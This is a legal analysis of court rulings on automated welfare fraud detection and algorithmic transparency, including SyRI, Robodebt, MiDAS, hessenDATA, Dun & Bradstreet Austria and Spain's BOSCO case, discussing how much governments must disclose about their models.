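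The list also does not prove that the indicators work. Without evidence that they do, they are open to the Hague court's complaint about the State's few examples of SyRI indicators (6.87–6.88). The city would be much safer from that complaint if it also published a comparison with random files.

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that openness might help a system survive a legal challenge. Appelman and colleagues call transparency largely a precondition for the real question, which is whether the system's effect on people's private lives is justified. Suppose one of the twelve indicators comes from caseworkers' notes about a client's relationships. Publishing that indicator would show how intrusive it is but would not make it less intrusive. I think Appelman and colleagues have the stronger argument, because the SyRI court itself treated the amount of data and the secrecy as separate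 problems.

The city's biggest weakness may be its legal basis, which could be weaker than SyRI's. SyRI had an Act of Parliament and a detailed decree behind it, whereas the city may have only a general power to check whether people are entitled to their benefits. Article 8 does not require an Act of Parliament. According to paragraph 6.66, any generally binding regulation is enough, and even judge-made law, as long as people can find the rule and foresee what it means for them. Whether a general power to check benefits allows a city to score everyone who receives one is the kind of question the Hague court left open. A modest and fairly open system could therefore fail a test that the court never applied to SyRI.

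#### The six agencies with a secret model

The six-agency system, as described in the table, would very probably fail in a Dutch court. It has both of SyRI's main defects, because outsiders cannot see how it selects people and nobody independent reviews the combined data. A government lawyer could argue that the system uses far less data than SyRI, since each agency supplies only one or two fields, and this would help with the second defect. But the profiles in the tribunal's cases also rested on objective criteria, and the agencies cannot show that theirs do because their model is secret.

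The government might offer to show the model to the judge in confidence. This could help a good deal in a dispute about one person's benefit, because the judge could check how the system had treated that person. It would help less if the claimants challenged the legislation itself, as they did in the SyRI case. The judge must then consider what the law permits, and it may permit the government to replace a sensible model with a much worse one later. The Hague court reasoned this way when it accepted that SyRI did not use deep learning but noted that the legislation left room for it (6.63).

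The outcome becomes uncertain if the law creates an independent commission. Such a commission would avoid the court's objections to the LSI, the steering group that advised on SyRI projects, if the agencies had to obtain its approval, the statute set out its powers, and it had members from outside the fraud-fighting agencies. The court did not say that a commission would need all these features, or that they would be enough.

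If this commission examines the combined data before each project, tests the model against random files, and publishes the results but not the indicators, the system seems to have a reasonable chance of being upheld under paragraph 6.95. The main remaining difficulty, raised in paragraph 6.90, is that a flagged person can hardly defend herself against a report whose reasons she does not know. Even if the commission establishes that very low water use is generally a useful indicator, it cannot know that one woman's meter is broken. She would need an opportunity to explain this before the flag harms her, and a law that kept both the model and the flag secret would not give her one.

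How Parliament had drafted the law would also matter. The Hague court held that the legislature has a special responsibility when it uses new technology, and Appelman and colleagues read this as a higher bar for governments. They conclude that a framework law, which sets general aims and leaves most of the details to later decrees, does not fit this responsibility well, because Parliament cannot weigh the intrusion of a system it has not yet seen. This is a sensible argument against such laws, but it may not be enough to strike one down. The SyRI court objected to what the Act and the decree together failed to provide, not to the use of a decree as such.

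### Where Article 8 does not apply

Australia and the United States are not parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, and the best-known challenges to automated welfare enforcement in those countries relied on other law.

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government used in the second half of the 2010s to claim back supposed overpayments of benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year, so the scheme spread them evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first 13 fortnights of a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she was on benefits for the other 13. The scheme would average her income to A$500 a fortnight, and she would seem to have concealed A$500 every time she claimed. If she could not disprove this,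 for example with old payslips, the government could demand repayment.

Deanna Amato, who had received such a demand, took the government to the Federal Court. The government conceded the case in 2019, and the court declared, with both sides' consent, that the averaged figures could not establish that she owed the debt. The dispute was about statutory authority. The law allowed the government to recover debts that existed, and an average did not show that she had one. As with SyRI, no higher court examined the reasoning, because the government stopped contesting the case.

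Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a computer system called MiDAS in 2013. When the system found a discrepancy between a claimant's information and an employer's, it sent the claimant questions, often through an online account they no longer used. If the claimant did not answer in time, the system could record a finding of fraud before any official had looked at the case. The agency then imposed penalties and took money from people's wages and tax refunds. The claimants in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* argued that the state had taken their property without due process, meaning proper notice and a real opportunity to be heard first. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek damages under the state constitution.

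Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS automated the finding that a person owed a debt or had committed fraud, whereas SyRI only selected people for investigation. This made the two systems more dangerous but also easier to challenge in court. Deanna Amato could dispute a Robodebt debt, and the Michigan claimants could point to money the state had taken. They didn't need access to a secret model, because Robodebt relied on an averaging method that anyone could check with a calculator, and Michigan's procedure gave people no fair chance to respond.

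A person whom a SyRI-like system merely flags in Michigan or Australia would have a harder case. She owes nothing and has lost nothing yet, and if investigators clear her, she may never learn about the flag. Under Article 8, the use of her data is already an interference that the government must justify. But a claim based on an unlawful debt or a loss of property has little basis until an official or a computer makes a decision against her.

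## What changes if the system uses machine learning, or if nobody outside knows what it uses?

The Hague District Court never found out what technology SyRI used, so its judgment is little help to a judge who has a machine-learning model to assess.

### Deep learning or a simple decision tree

The two sides gave incompatible descriptions of SyRI. The claimants said the government used data mining, which searches large files for patterns nobody has specified beforehand, and deep learning, a kind of machine learning that passes data through many layers of calculation. The State said SyRI compared existing facts using a simple decision tree.

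The claimants relied on a Council of State opinion about digitisation that used SyRI as an example. The Council thought SyRI was in line with deep learning and self-learning systems, since those look for as many links as possible without preconceived notions. But the passage the court quoted is about the range of files SyRI could link and gives no details of the software. The government replied that the Council was mistaken, and that SyRI only looked for discrepancies between records and did not predict whether anyone would commit an offence.

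The line between a discrepancy and a prediction is less clear than this suggests. It is a discrepancy if someone receives both a benefit for single people and a healthcare allowance for married couples. Once officials turn that discrepancy into points and apply a cut-off, they are estimating how likely it is that something is wrong. The legislation defined a risk report as a finding of "increased risk".

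The phrase "decision tree" also doesn't settle whether SyRI used machine learning. An official can write a decision tree by hand, or a computer can produce one from old cases by searching for the questions that best separate fraud from honest claims, so the State's description could have been accurate either way. The court came close to this point in paragraph 6.90, where it complained that it could not verify how the tree "is generated".

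In paragraph 6.49 the court said it could not assess the State's account, because the State had deliberately withheld the model and the indicators and had offered no other information that anyone could check. The judges relied on what ministers had told parliament, and accepted "as a factual assumption" that the government was not using deep learning or data mining at the time (6.51). They could instead have held the missing information against the State and presumed that the claimants were right. In 6.53 they also assumed that the government was not developing new risk profiles from linked files, while admitting that they could not verify this either.

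These assumptions did little to help the State. Also in 6.51, the court found that the legislation left room for predictive analysis, deep learning and data mining. The decree's definition of a risk model did not exclude them, analysts could adjust a model after each project, and the ministry could develop new ones. The court considered both its assumption about current practice and the room left by the law when it assessed how serious the intrusion was (6.63).

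This is a sensible way to review legislation, because a government can replace its software after winning the case. But the outcome reveals little about any particular technology, since a short list of hand-written rules and a deep-learning model would have received the same judgment under the same statute.

### Is the ruling neutral about technology?

The judgment can be read to mean that the technology does not matter. The court thought it irrelevant whether SyRI counted as "big data" (6.52 and 6.64), and the transparency requirement in paragraph 6.95 contains no exception for simple models or extra condition for complex ones. Appelman and colleagues would welcome this reading, because they think debates about automated systems focus too much on how the technology works and which legal category it belongs in. They also doubt that more technical openness would have ended the parties' argument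 about labels.

The other reading is that the judgment contains too little about technology to guide a machine-learning case. This reading is consistent with van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius's doubts about the judgment's wider legal effect.

Both readings seem right about different things. Under the ruling, the government must justify its model whatever software it uses. But the court did not explain what would count as insight into a trained model. If a model has twelve hand-written indicators, the government can publish the list, the points and the cut-off, and a resident can work out her own score. The government could also publish everything about a model with several hundred variables and a file of computed weights, and she might still have no idea why the system picked her. It is hard to tell from 6.95 whether publishing all of that would provide insight or whether the government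 would need compensating safeguards as well.

For this reason, Appelman and colleagues probably go a little too far in treating the technology as only a starting point. The effect on people should decide how much justification a government owes, but the kinds of justification the government can give depend on how the model was developed.

### Where the answers in the training data come from

Models of this kind were in use in the Netherlands during the SyRI case. The Council of State wrote, in the opinion the claimants cited, that some municipalities used algorithms to select possible cases of social assistance fraud. The algorithms drew on dates of birth, family composition, benefit history, and records from the tax administration, the land registry and the vehicle authority.

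Computer scientists use the word "labels" for the known answers in the old cases. In Gerards's terrorism example in *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), the labels come from past convictions.

In welfare, the labels come from earlier investigations. This is a problem because a city has labels only for the people it has investigated. Suppose a city has 10,000 benefit recipients in the north and 10,000 in the south, and 10% of the files in each half contain an irregularity. Inspectors have checked 2,000 random files in the north and 500 in the south, and found 200 irregularities in the north and 50 in the south.

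If the programmer counts everyone who was never caught as honest, the north has a fraud rate of 2% and the south 0.5%. The model will then rate fraud as four times as likely in the north, although the true rates are the same. If the programmer uses only the investigated files, both rates are 10% and the error disappears. But if inspectors in the south had acted only on tip-offs and found 150 irregularities in their 500 files, the south's rate would be 30%, and the model's scores would direct inspectors there instead.

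None of this would be visible in the finished weights. To find the error, an outsider would need to know how the city had chosen its old investigations, and a government could publish all of its software without revealing that. The label can also be misleading. If the city records every overpayment as an irregularity, the model will learn to find people who fill in forms badly as well as people who cheat.

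A hand-written rule can also rest on the same lopsided experience. An inspector who has worked in the north for ten years may well believe that people there cheat more. Someone can ask the inspector for evidence, but people can easily mistake a computed weight for evidence that the belief is true.

### Many small reasons

In SyRI's points table, one contradiction between two benefits was worth five of the six points needed to flag a resident, and the resident could dispute that contradiction. A trained model often has no single item like this to dispute, because its score depends on hundreds of variables that each have very little influence.

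Suppose that 2% of recipients commit fraud, and that a model multiplies a person's odds of fraud by 1.05 for each of 40 minor facts that apply to her. Odds of 2 to 98 are about 0.0204, so her odds become

$$0.0204 \times 1.05^{40} \approx 0.144$$

which is a probability of about 12.6%. Her estimated risk has risen sixfold, yet no single fact raised the odds by more than 5%. If she proves that one of the 40 facts is wrong, the estimate only falls to about 12%. An honest explanation of her score would be a list of 40 trivial items, none of which looks like a reason to suspect anyone.

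This example is simple because each fact has the same effect whatever the others are. Many trained models also use combinations of facts. Low water use might raise the score of a family of four but make no difference for someone who lives alone. With 300 variables there are 44,850 possible pairs, and a model can also use combinations of three or more. The patterns do not have to make sense to people. Gerards mentions that an algorithm might connect late booking and frequent visits to the airport toilet with terrorism, only because they occur together in the data.

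The Council of State concluded from this that if the official using a self-learning system doesn't understand why it finds a link, a public body that bases its actions partly on that system cannot properly justify them. This goes too far for a decision to stop someone's benefit. A city can open a file because of a score it can't explain and later justify its decision with bank statements and witnesses, much as Delft did after the water-bill comparison. The argument is stronger for the selection itself, because if the investigation finds nothing, the city has no other evidence to justify having picked the person.

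### What an explanation afterwards can show

Some methods can explain a model's result after the fact. One type searches for the smallest change that would have altered the result. For example, the model would not have flagged this woman if her water use had been 30 cubic metres instead of 10. She then knows to check her water record, which is very useful if her meter is broken.

Another type of explanation divides the score among the variables. A widely used version, based on Shapley values, adds the variables one at a time in every possible order and averages what each contributes. Suppose a model gives 6 points to someone who has both low water use and a benefit for single people, but nothing for either fact alone. Whichever fact comes second adds all 6 points, so each receives an average of 3. The explanation "low water use: 3 points" is correct under this method, but the person scored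 will probably take it to mean that low water use counts against everyone, which is false.

Some methods also fit a simpler model that imitates the original for cases close to one person's, so the accuracy of the explanation depends on how closely the two models match. All of these methods describe how the model behaves, but they cannot establish that the old investigations were a fair sample, that low water use is related to fraud, or that the meter reading was right. A court that received such an explanation would know more than the Hague judges did, but would still lack the evidence of validation that they asked for in 6.89 and 6.90.

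In one respect, a trained model is easier to check than a set of rules. It is built from past cases and their outcomes, so the data for testing it usually exists, whereas officials can write rules without ever measuring whether they work. An auditor could use cases kept out of the training to compare the files the model selects with randomly chosen ones, without having to understand all 300 variables.

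### What retraining does to an earlier approval

Fraud patterns, benefit rules and neighbourhoods change, so a model that stays the same will gradually become less accurate. Gerards compares training to taking a snapshot. A model that cannot adapt to new data soon loses relevance, but if a model updates itself, people can very easily lose track of how it works.

Suppose an independent commission tests a city's model in January, finds that flagged files are four times as likely as random ones to contain an irregularity, and approves it. In June the city retrains the model on the past half-year's investigations, most of which involved people the January version had flagged. The new version has different weights and may be unable to detect kinds of fraud that the old one never flagged, so the January result is not reliable evidence of how well it works.

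It is sensible to approve one numbered version at a time, keep the old versions, and test each new one on a random sample before anyone uses it. The Hague court treated the possibility of adjusting SyRI's model as one of the relevant circumstances (6.82), but did not explain how much it mattered.

A self-learning system makes this sort of control much harder, because there may be no point where one version ends and the next begins.

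| | Rules written by officials | Trained model, fixed during use | Self-learning system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of the weights** | An official's judgment | Old cases | Old cases, plus new ones during use |
| **What officials can explain** | Why they chose each rule | How they trained and tested the model | How the updating works |
| **What an approval covers** | The rules, until someone changes them | One version | The system as it was on the day of approval |
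| **Best available check** | Reading the rules and testing them | Testing on random files | Repeated testing, with a record of every change |

The difference between the last two columns matters a good deal in law, because the European judges who have dealt with machine learning worried mostly about systems that change themselves.

### The EU court and the word "pre-determined"

The most direct ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), concerns policing. Under an EU directive, airlines send booking data to a national unit, which searches the data for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The procedure resembles SyRI's two phases. Software first checks every passenger's data against databases and "pre-determined criteria", and an official then reviews each match before the unit passes it on.

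In paragraph 194 the court held that criteria do not count as pre-determined if they come from a self-learning system "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weights. It added in paragraph 195 that artificial intelligence is opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program produced a match. The official's review could then become pointless, and the passenger could lose the right to an effective remedy in court under Article 47 of the EU Charter.

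Commentators disagree about how much this forbids. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* describes the passage as aimed at limiting self-learning algorithms in the development of the criteria, which would also affect the training stage. Gerards finds the passage ambiguous, and thinks it seems to allow machine learning for setting criteria but only under very strict conditions.

The wording of paragraph 194 supports the more permissive view. If a computer proposes criteria, an official reviews them, and they then stay fixed, the system is not modifying itself without human review. But the reasoning in paragraph 195 does not depend on self-modification. A fixed model with 300 interacting variables can be just as hard to understand as one that modifies itself. A government lawyer would therefore rely on paragraph 194, and a claimant on paragraph 195.

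The Dutch decree on SyRI defined a risk model as one consisting of *predetermined* indicators, almost the same word as in the directive, but the Hague court held in 2020 that this definition left room for deep learning. The two rulings are compatible if "predetermined" excludes only criteria that change without a person's approval. A deep-learning model that analysts train, approve and then leave unchanged would then satisfy both the decree and the directive. If the word also excludes criteria that nobody can understand, the Hague court read the decree too broadly, and the State had a better defence than it realised.

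### Can a human reviewer make up for an opaque model?

The EU judges relied heavily on the official who reviews each match, partly because they expected many false positives. Even a fairly accurate model can flag more honest people than fraudsters when honest people are far more numerous. For example, if 200 of 10,000 benefit recipients are committing fraud, a model that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else will flag 180 fraudsters and 980 honest people. About 84% of the people flagged will have done nothing wrong.

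A reviewer who knows why the model flagged a person can check that reason and clear her quickly. A reviewer who doesn't know must either investigate all 1,160 people from scratch or trust the score. The court therefore required member states to give reviewers clear, objective criteria, and it required the unit to keep records of both stages. It also required the search criteria to take account of "exonerating" circumstances as well as incriminating ones. In a SyRI-like system, that might mean subtracting points for a recent divorce, which often explains why two benefits don't match.

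Gerards doubts the emphasis on human review. She argues that people also think in stereotypes, and that it is far from obvious they would make fewer mistakes or be more transparent than an algorithm. She puts more trust in the court's demands for documentation and outside supervision. That seems right for welfare too, where a reviewer may have only minutes for each file and the same local prejudices as the people who made the old labels.

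### Does the EU ruling reach welfare?

The prohibition on self-learning systems does not itself extend to welfare cases. It rests on the court's interpretation of one word in a directive on air passengers, and a welfare statute might not contain that wording. The court did not weigh the fight against terrorism and find it insufficient to justify such systems. This weakens an argument that a welfare claimant might make, that if governments may not use self-learning systems even against terrorists, they certainly may not use them against people who overclaim a housing allowance.

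The argument about remedies applies more easily outside policing, because Article 47 of the Charter can apply where a dispute involves rights under EU law, as a dispute over the use of personal data usually does. Verfassungsblog (2023) discussed paragraph 195 together with Dutch visa decisions, after the Dutch data protection authority questioned the government's use of profiling in those decisions. Schröder, in *Effective judicial remedy against the competent supervisory authority*, considers the ruling particularly important for the use of artificial intelligence in public administration generally.

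Still, a welfare claimant would have to show that the model's opacity left her without an effective remedy. If the agency stopped her benefit based on ordinary evidence, she can dispute that evidence, and a judge may consider that enough. Her case is stronger if the score itself harmed her, for instance by keeping her in a register for two years.

### The German court and police software

German judges faced a problem much closer to the one the SyRI court faced. The state of Hesse had bought software from the American company Palantir in 2017 and ran it as hessenDATA. It linked police databases and could also draw on material such as telephone records and data from seized phones. Police used it in about 14,000 cases a year, and 2,099 people had access. Hamburg had passed a similar law but never applied it.

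Hesse used no artificial intelligence, according to *Artificial intelligence in court*, a text from the Bavarian research institute bidt, but its law was broad enough to permit it. The judges therefore set their standards on the assumption that police might use it. The court in the SyRI case used the same method and reached a similar result. In *Automated data analysis* (2023), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found that Hesse's and Hamburg's rules on preventive analysis violated the right to informational self-determination, the German constitutional right to control the use of one's personal data. Hamburg's rule was void immediately, while Hesse could keep using its own until the end of September 2023 under strict conditions.

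Hamburg's legislators replaced "data analysis" with "data interpretation" in their law, mainly to make clear that they did not mean self-learning algorithms, but the law was still struck down. Changing a term in a statute is no substitute for a rule that limits which methods the police may use.

The German judgment is more useful here than the Dutch one because the judges explained how the method affects the seriousness of the intrusion. A simple cross-check, in which an officer enters a person's details and looks for matches, is at the lower end. The intrusion grows when the software makes more links between files, searches without starting from a known suspect or fact, or looks for statistical peculiarities that nobody had reason to search for. It is especially serious when a machine evaluates how dangerous a particular person is.

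Self-learning systems can be particularly intrusive on this scale. The judges feared that such systems could move so far from what people had programmed that the state could no longer supervise them. They allowed police to use them only with special procedural safeguards. But they said that fixed, rule-based software can also be too complex for its users and the people affected to scrutinise. A government that promises its system does not learn, as the Dutch State did, may therefore still face the same criticism.

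The Federal Constitutional Court also gave legislators a choice. They may permit far-reaching methods if police can use them only against an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty, or they may set a lower threshold if the law itself narrowly limits the data and methods. Legislators can leave details to the authorities, who must then set and publish general criteria.

### Applying the German scale to benefits

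The first of those options is of little use to a welfare agency. Overpaid benefits do not endanger anyone's life, and the German threshold comes from cases on covert surveillance. If a court applied that threshold unchanged to welfare, agencies could hardly use complex models. A court would more likely borrow the scale and adapt the threshold, since a letter from a benefits office usually has milder consequences than a police operation.

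On that scale, SyRI would rank fairly high. It could combine a very wide range of records, it started without a suspect, and its output was an assessment of a named person. The invented city that applies twelve published indicators to its own files would rank much lower. A trained model that uses the same files would fall between them, and a judge could rank it there without deciding whether to call it artificial intelligence.

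The two courts differ about people whom the software does not flag. The German judges considered the intrusion less severe if the comparison takes seconds and a person who does not match hears nothing more from the police. The Hague court held that quickly destroying these people's data did not remove the need for transparency. A government with a large machine-learning system would prefer the German approach, because the system flags almost none of the people in its files. But the German judges still treated the processing as an intrusion on everyone whose data the police used.

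Neither court described the safeguards that would make an opaque model acceptable. The German judges said the state might have to monitor how complex software performs over time, which would help with retraining, but they expressly left the specific requirements for another case. They also did not examine whether existing safeguards were adequate for self-learning systems, because the complainants had not argued that point in enough detail.

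A government can avoid part of this difficulty when it drafts the law. If a welfare statute simply allows "automated analysis", a judge following both courts' method would consider the most intrusive system that the phrase permits. If the statute instead bans self-learning systems, limits the agency to listed data and requires a new approval for every version of the model, the judge has a much narrower range of systems to consider, even if the model stays secret.

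This works only when someone challenges the legislation. If the Rotterdam woman disputes what happened to her, the judge needs the version of the model that scored her. An agency that has since retrained the model without keeping a copy may be unable to produce that version.

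## How much must the state reveal about a fraud-detection model?

The SyRI judgment sets no minimum for what the state must reveal about a model. The Hague District Court required either insight into the model or compensating safeguards (6.95), but it refused to order the State to hand over the risk models the claimants requested from two projects, G.A.L.O.P. II and Capelle aan den IJssel (6.115). It said that an administrative court procedure with sufficient safeguards was available for such a request, and that the State did not have to disclose the model just because the legislation was unlawful.

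These two paragraphs are consistent. The State lost its legislation because of secrecy, but it could then choose to disclose the model, add safeguards or give up SyRI. It gave up SyRI, so it did not have to show anyone the model. Claimants can therefore win a case like this without learning how the system worked.

The court did not name the administrative procedure, but it probably meant a freedom of information request, followed by an appeal if the government refused. Dutch administrative judges can read documents that a public body withholds from the other side, which would explain the court's mention of safeguards.

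### Seven things to reveal and four audiences

A government can release some parts of a model and keep others secret. The Dutch government published SyRI's data categories and a few example indicators, but little else. The table shows what four audiences could check with each kind of information.

| | The public | The person flagged | A supervisor | A judge in closed session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
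| **Existence of the system** | Whether anyone should challenge it | Whether to ask if she is in a register | Which agencies to inspect | Whether the agency used a system it had not mentioned |
| **Data sources** | Whether the range of data is excessive | Whether the records about her are correct | Whether the project needs the combined data | Whether the law allows each source |
| **Indicators** | Whether any seem irrelevant or biased | Which facts she should correct or explain | Whether there is evidence for each one | Whether the criteria are objective |
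| **Weights** | How much each fact counts | Whether her score adds up | Whether the weights fit the evidence | Whether one weak fact produced most of her score |
| **Cut-off** | How readily the agency flags people | How close she was to the line | Whether the agency has moved it, and why | Whether she was really above it |
| **Validation results** | Whether the system does better than random checks | Very little about her own case | Whether the tests were sound | Whether the benefit justifies the intrusion |
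| **Code** | Programming errors, if experts look for them | Very little without an expert | Whether the software does what the agency claims | The same, with an expert's help |

From this table, the Rotterdam woman with the broken water meter needs only the indicator that counted against her and the record behind it. The code would be almost useless to her. A judge who reads the model in private can check whether she scored 7 and whether the cut-off was 6, but only the agency can comment on what the judge reads. She will not know to tell the judge that the meter was broken unless someone tells her that her water use mattered.

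Public algorithm registers mostly cover the first two rows. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched registers in 2020, and the Dutch government opened a national one in December 2022. An entry typically describes a system's purpose, the data it uses and the body responsible for it. An entry for SyRI would have changed little in that case, since everyone involved already knew the system existed. Registration could have mattered much more in the childcare benefits scandal, where the profiling was secret. But agencies write their own entries, so readers of a register without test results or outside checks must still rely on the agency's word.

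### Would disclosure help fraudsters?

The one reason the State gave for keeping SyRI's model secret was that people could adjust their conduct if they knew how it worked (6.49). The court recorded this argument but did not decide whether it was right. Human Rights Watch's *Dutch Ruling a Victory for Rights of the Poor* reports that the court was not persuaded that the authorities had to hide the model. That goes further than the judgment, in which the court objected to the effects of the secrecy but not to the State's reason for it.

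The State's argument has some force. Suppose a fraudster scores 7 in the invented points table for SyRI, including 2 points for very low water use, and the cut-off is 6. If she knows only the indicators, she may guess that she should use more water, but she won't know whether that would be enough. If she also knows the points and the cut-off, she can see that leaving a tap running would lower her score to 5 and take her off the list.

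The weights and cut-off are especially useful to someone trying to evade the system, while an honest person mostly needs the indicators. This is a reason to publish the indicators first, though a weaker one when the list is short and every item on it is easy to change.

The usual reply to the State is that many indicators cannot be gamed. People cannot change their age or benefit history, and they have little control over what an employer reports to the tax administration. With some indicators, the easiest way to avoid a flag is to obey the rules. One example the government published was a bank account with assets that the tax administration knew about and the municipality did not. A claimant who reads this and declares the account removes the discrepancy by doing what the law requires. But she could instead move the money into her brother's name, so the reply is only partly right for this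 indicator, and it fails almost completely for water use.

An agency could decide which indicators on its list people could easily manipulate. The Dutch government gave the court no such analysis. It treated the whole model as secret, even though it had published several indicators itself and the water comparison had been public for years. The French family-benefits agency has since published its 2026 model, so a large agency can evidently decide that the risk of manipulation is acceptable.

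Researchers at the University of Antwerp accept that governments must reveal some indicators to counter discrimination, but they fear that revealing all of them would help organised criminal groups, which they hold responsible for the vast majority of social security fraud in the EU. They give no figures for that share. They also describe SyRI as machine learning, which the court never established. Their concern would be stronger for a short points table, because a score that depends on hundreds of facts is harder to manipulate.

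Organised groups do have more to gain from a published list of indicators than a single claimant does, since they can use it for many claims, but they are also better at working out the indicators without one. A group that submits 200 false claims with different details can infer some of the indicators from which claims investigators pick. Secrecy has the benefit of making this slower and more expensive, but it probably hides the indicators from ordinary residents more effectively than from the groups the researchers are worried about. SyRI's neighbourhood projects were also not an obvious way to look for organised crime.

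The argument that people would adjust their conduct to avoid detection also applies only to some audiences. A judge or a data protection officer would not use the information to fake water use and keep a benefit. They could leak it, but governments already trust courts and supervisors with far more dangerous secrets. The State's reason might therefore justify withholding the cut-off from the public, but it hardly explains why the judges in The Hague received no verifiable information at all.

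According to the Antwerp researchers, tax officials in other EU countries have noticed the SyRI case, but legislators and courts have not given them a satisfactory answer on how much to disclose. Two rulings from 2025 answer parts of that question.

### A refused phone contract

The first ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began with a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. An operator refused it to a woman known as CK because an automated credit assessment had found that she was not creditworthy. Despite this finding, the score she received from the company behind the assessment, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, suggested that her credit was very good. The company claimed that a trade secret protected it from telling her more.

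CK had won a final court decision that the company owed her meaningful information, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce it. A Viennese court then asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

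The EU judges instead interpreted Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a company cannot simply hand over a complex formula or describe every step in detail (paragraph 59). The system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it (61). The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result (62).

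The court held that a company cannot decide for itself that a trade secret outweighs the right of access. It must give the information it claims is protected to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and determines how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally ruled out access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be balanced case by case and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance (75). *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, notes that this interpretation also binds courts in other member states that face a similar issue.

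The ruling requires an organisation that relies on a trade secret to show the material to someone who can test the claim, which would have been very useful to the SyRI claimants.

The EU court's ruling does not settle how much a government must reveal about a secret model that selects people for investigation. It concerns automated decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR, and the Hague court left open whether a SyRI risk report is one. Article 15(1)(h) requires an explanation "at least in those cases", so one could argue that other profiling requires one too, but the EU court did not decide that.

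The reason for secrecy also differs, because CK's case concerned a company's commercial interests, whereas a benefits agency would say it needs to protect its investigations. Article 23 of the GDPR lets governments restrict the right of access by law for several public purposes, including social security and official inspections. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate and respect the essence of people's rights, and the law must include safeguards against abuse where relevant. A statute that kept every detail of every fraud model secret forever would be hard to defend on those terms, but one that delayed explanations until an investigation had ended would have a much better chance.

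The kind of explanation the court suggested to CK's judges also creates a problem for a fraud agency. If the agency tells an honest person how much water use would have kept her off the list, it has to tell a fraudster too, and someone who collected a few dozen such letters could probably narrow down the model's points and cut-off. Delaying the explanation until an investigation is over protects that investigation, but people could still use the letters to work out the model. An agency could give a less precise explanation, such as "your water use was unusually low", which would still be enough for the honest person to get her meter checked.

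### Source code for a watchdog

Spain's Supreme Court went further in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), which gave a non-profit access to an entire government computer program. The program, BOSCO, checks who qualifies for Spain's electricity discount for vulnerable consumers. An electricity company enters an applicant's details, and BOSCO returns a green or red flag that the company has to follow. BOSCO gives no reasons when it finds that an applicant does not qualify.

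Civio, a group in Madrid that monitors public bodies, first asked for the source code in 2018, after hearing from people who thought BOSCO had wrongly turned them down (Civio 2025). One was a widowed pensioner who, according to FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code in the Spanish Court* (2026), qualified whatever her income, but whose application the program rejected. FSFE, which campaigns for free software, also reports that about 1.5 million people received the discount after the change, down from 2.4 million under the old scheme. But the government had tightened the rules at the same time and made everyone register again, so the drop is not good evidence of a fault in the program.

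Spain's transparency council told the ministry in 2019 to release the technical specification and test results, but not the code. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* includes a functional analysis and a set of use cases. Two lower courts agreed that the code could stay secret. The Supreme Court overruled them on 11 September 2025, holding that a functional explanation was not enough. Civio wanted to check whether the program followed the legal rules on who gets the discount, and the judges considered a precise check impossible without the code.

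The government argued that the code was its intellectual property. The court accepted this but gave it little weight, because public officials had created the program to carry out a public task, not to recover an investment in a market. The government could also limit any damage by making Civio promise to keep the code confidential or to use it only for this purpose.

Its second argument was security. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre had advised that revealing source code makes any program's weaknesses more serious. The judges answered that if this general risk were enough to justify secrecy, nobody could ever obtain the code of a public program. They also thought outside scrutiny could help find weaknesses, and noted that Spain had published the code of its Covid-19 tracing app.

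The two 2025 rulings dealt with different requests, so they conflict less than they seem to. CK wanted to understand and contest one result, and the EU court said that a formula is not a proper explanation. The Spanish court said that an explanation cannot replace the code in a case where Civio wanted to test a program that affected everyone who applied. The Spanish judges recognized the difference, writing that the GDPR's duty to explain is not the same as a duty to give access to code.

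They also gave weight to the lack of an independent authority in Spain to check whether such programs worked properly. This reasoning resembles the Hague court's idea of compensating safeguards. If an independent body had been testing BOSCO, the government would have had a stronger case for refusing Civio, though not necessarily a winning one.

### Why BOSCO does not settle it either

BOSCO applies rules that anybody can look up in the law. Applicants would learn nothing new from its code about who is entitled to the discount, so publishing it gives them no new way to cheat. Civio could also check the code against the law. If a widowed pensioner legally qualifies and the program rejects her, the program is wrong. A fraud model can't be checked this way. Its code might show that low water use is worth 2 points, but no statute sets that number, so an outsider would need the validation results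 to judge whether it is reasonable. A trained model's code may reveal even less.

BOSCO also decides whether a person receives a benefit, and the Spanish data protection authority has classified its results as automated decisions under Article 22. The Supreme Court repeatedly stressed this effect on people's social rights. A model that only selects people for investigation affects them less directly, and a government would certainly rely on that difference.

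The ruling applies only in Spain, as FSFE acknowledges. FSFE suggests that Article 42 of the EU Charter could support the same result elsewhere, but that article covers documents held by the EU's own institutions, bodies and agencies, so it is a weak basis for a claim against a national ministry. FSFE also notes that a volunteer in the Netherlands failed to obtain the source code of an app that shows parliamentary debates. The case is a poor guide to how a Dutch judge would treat a welfare system, because the app isn't used to make decisions about people. Even in Spain, the Supreme Court held only that transparency may sometimes require access to code, depending on the interests involved, and did not create a general right to it.

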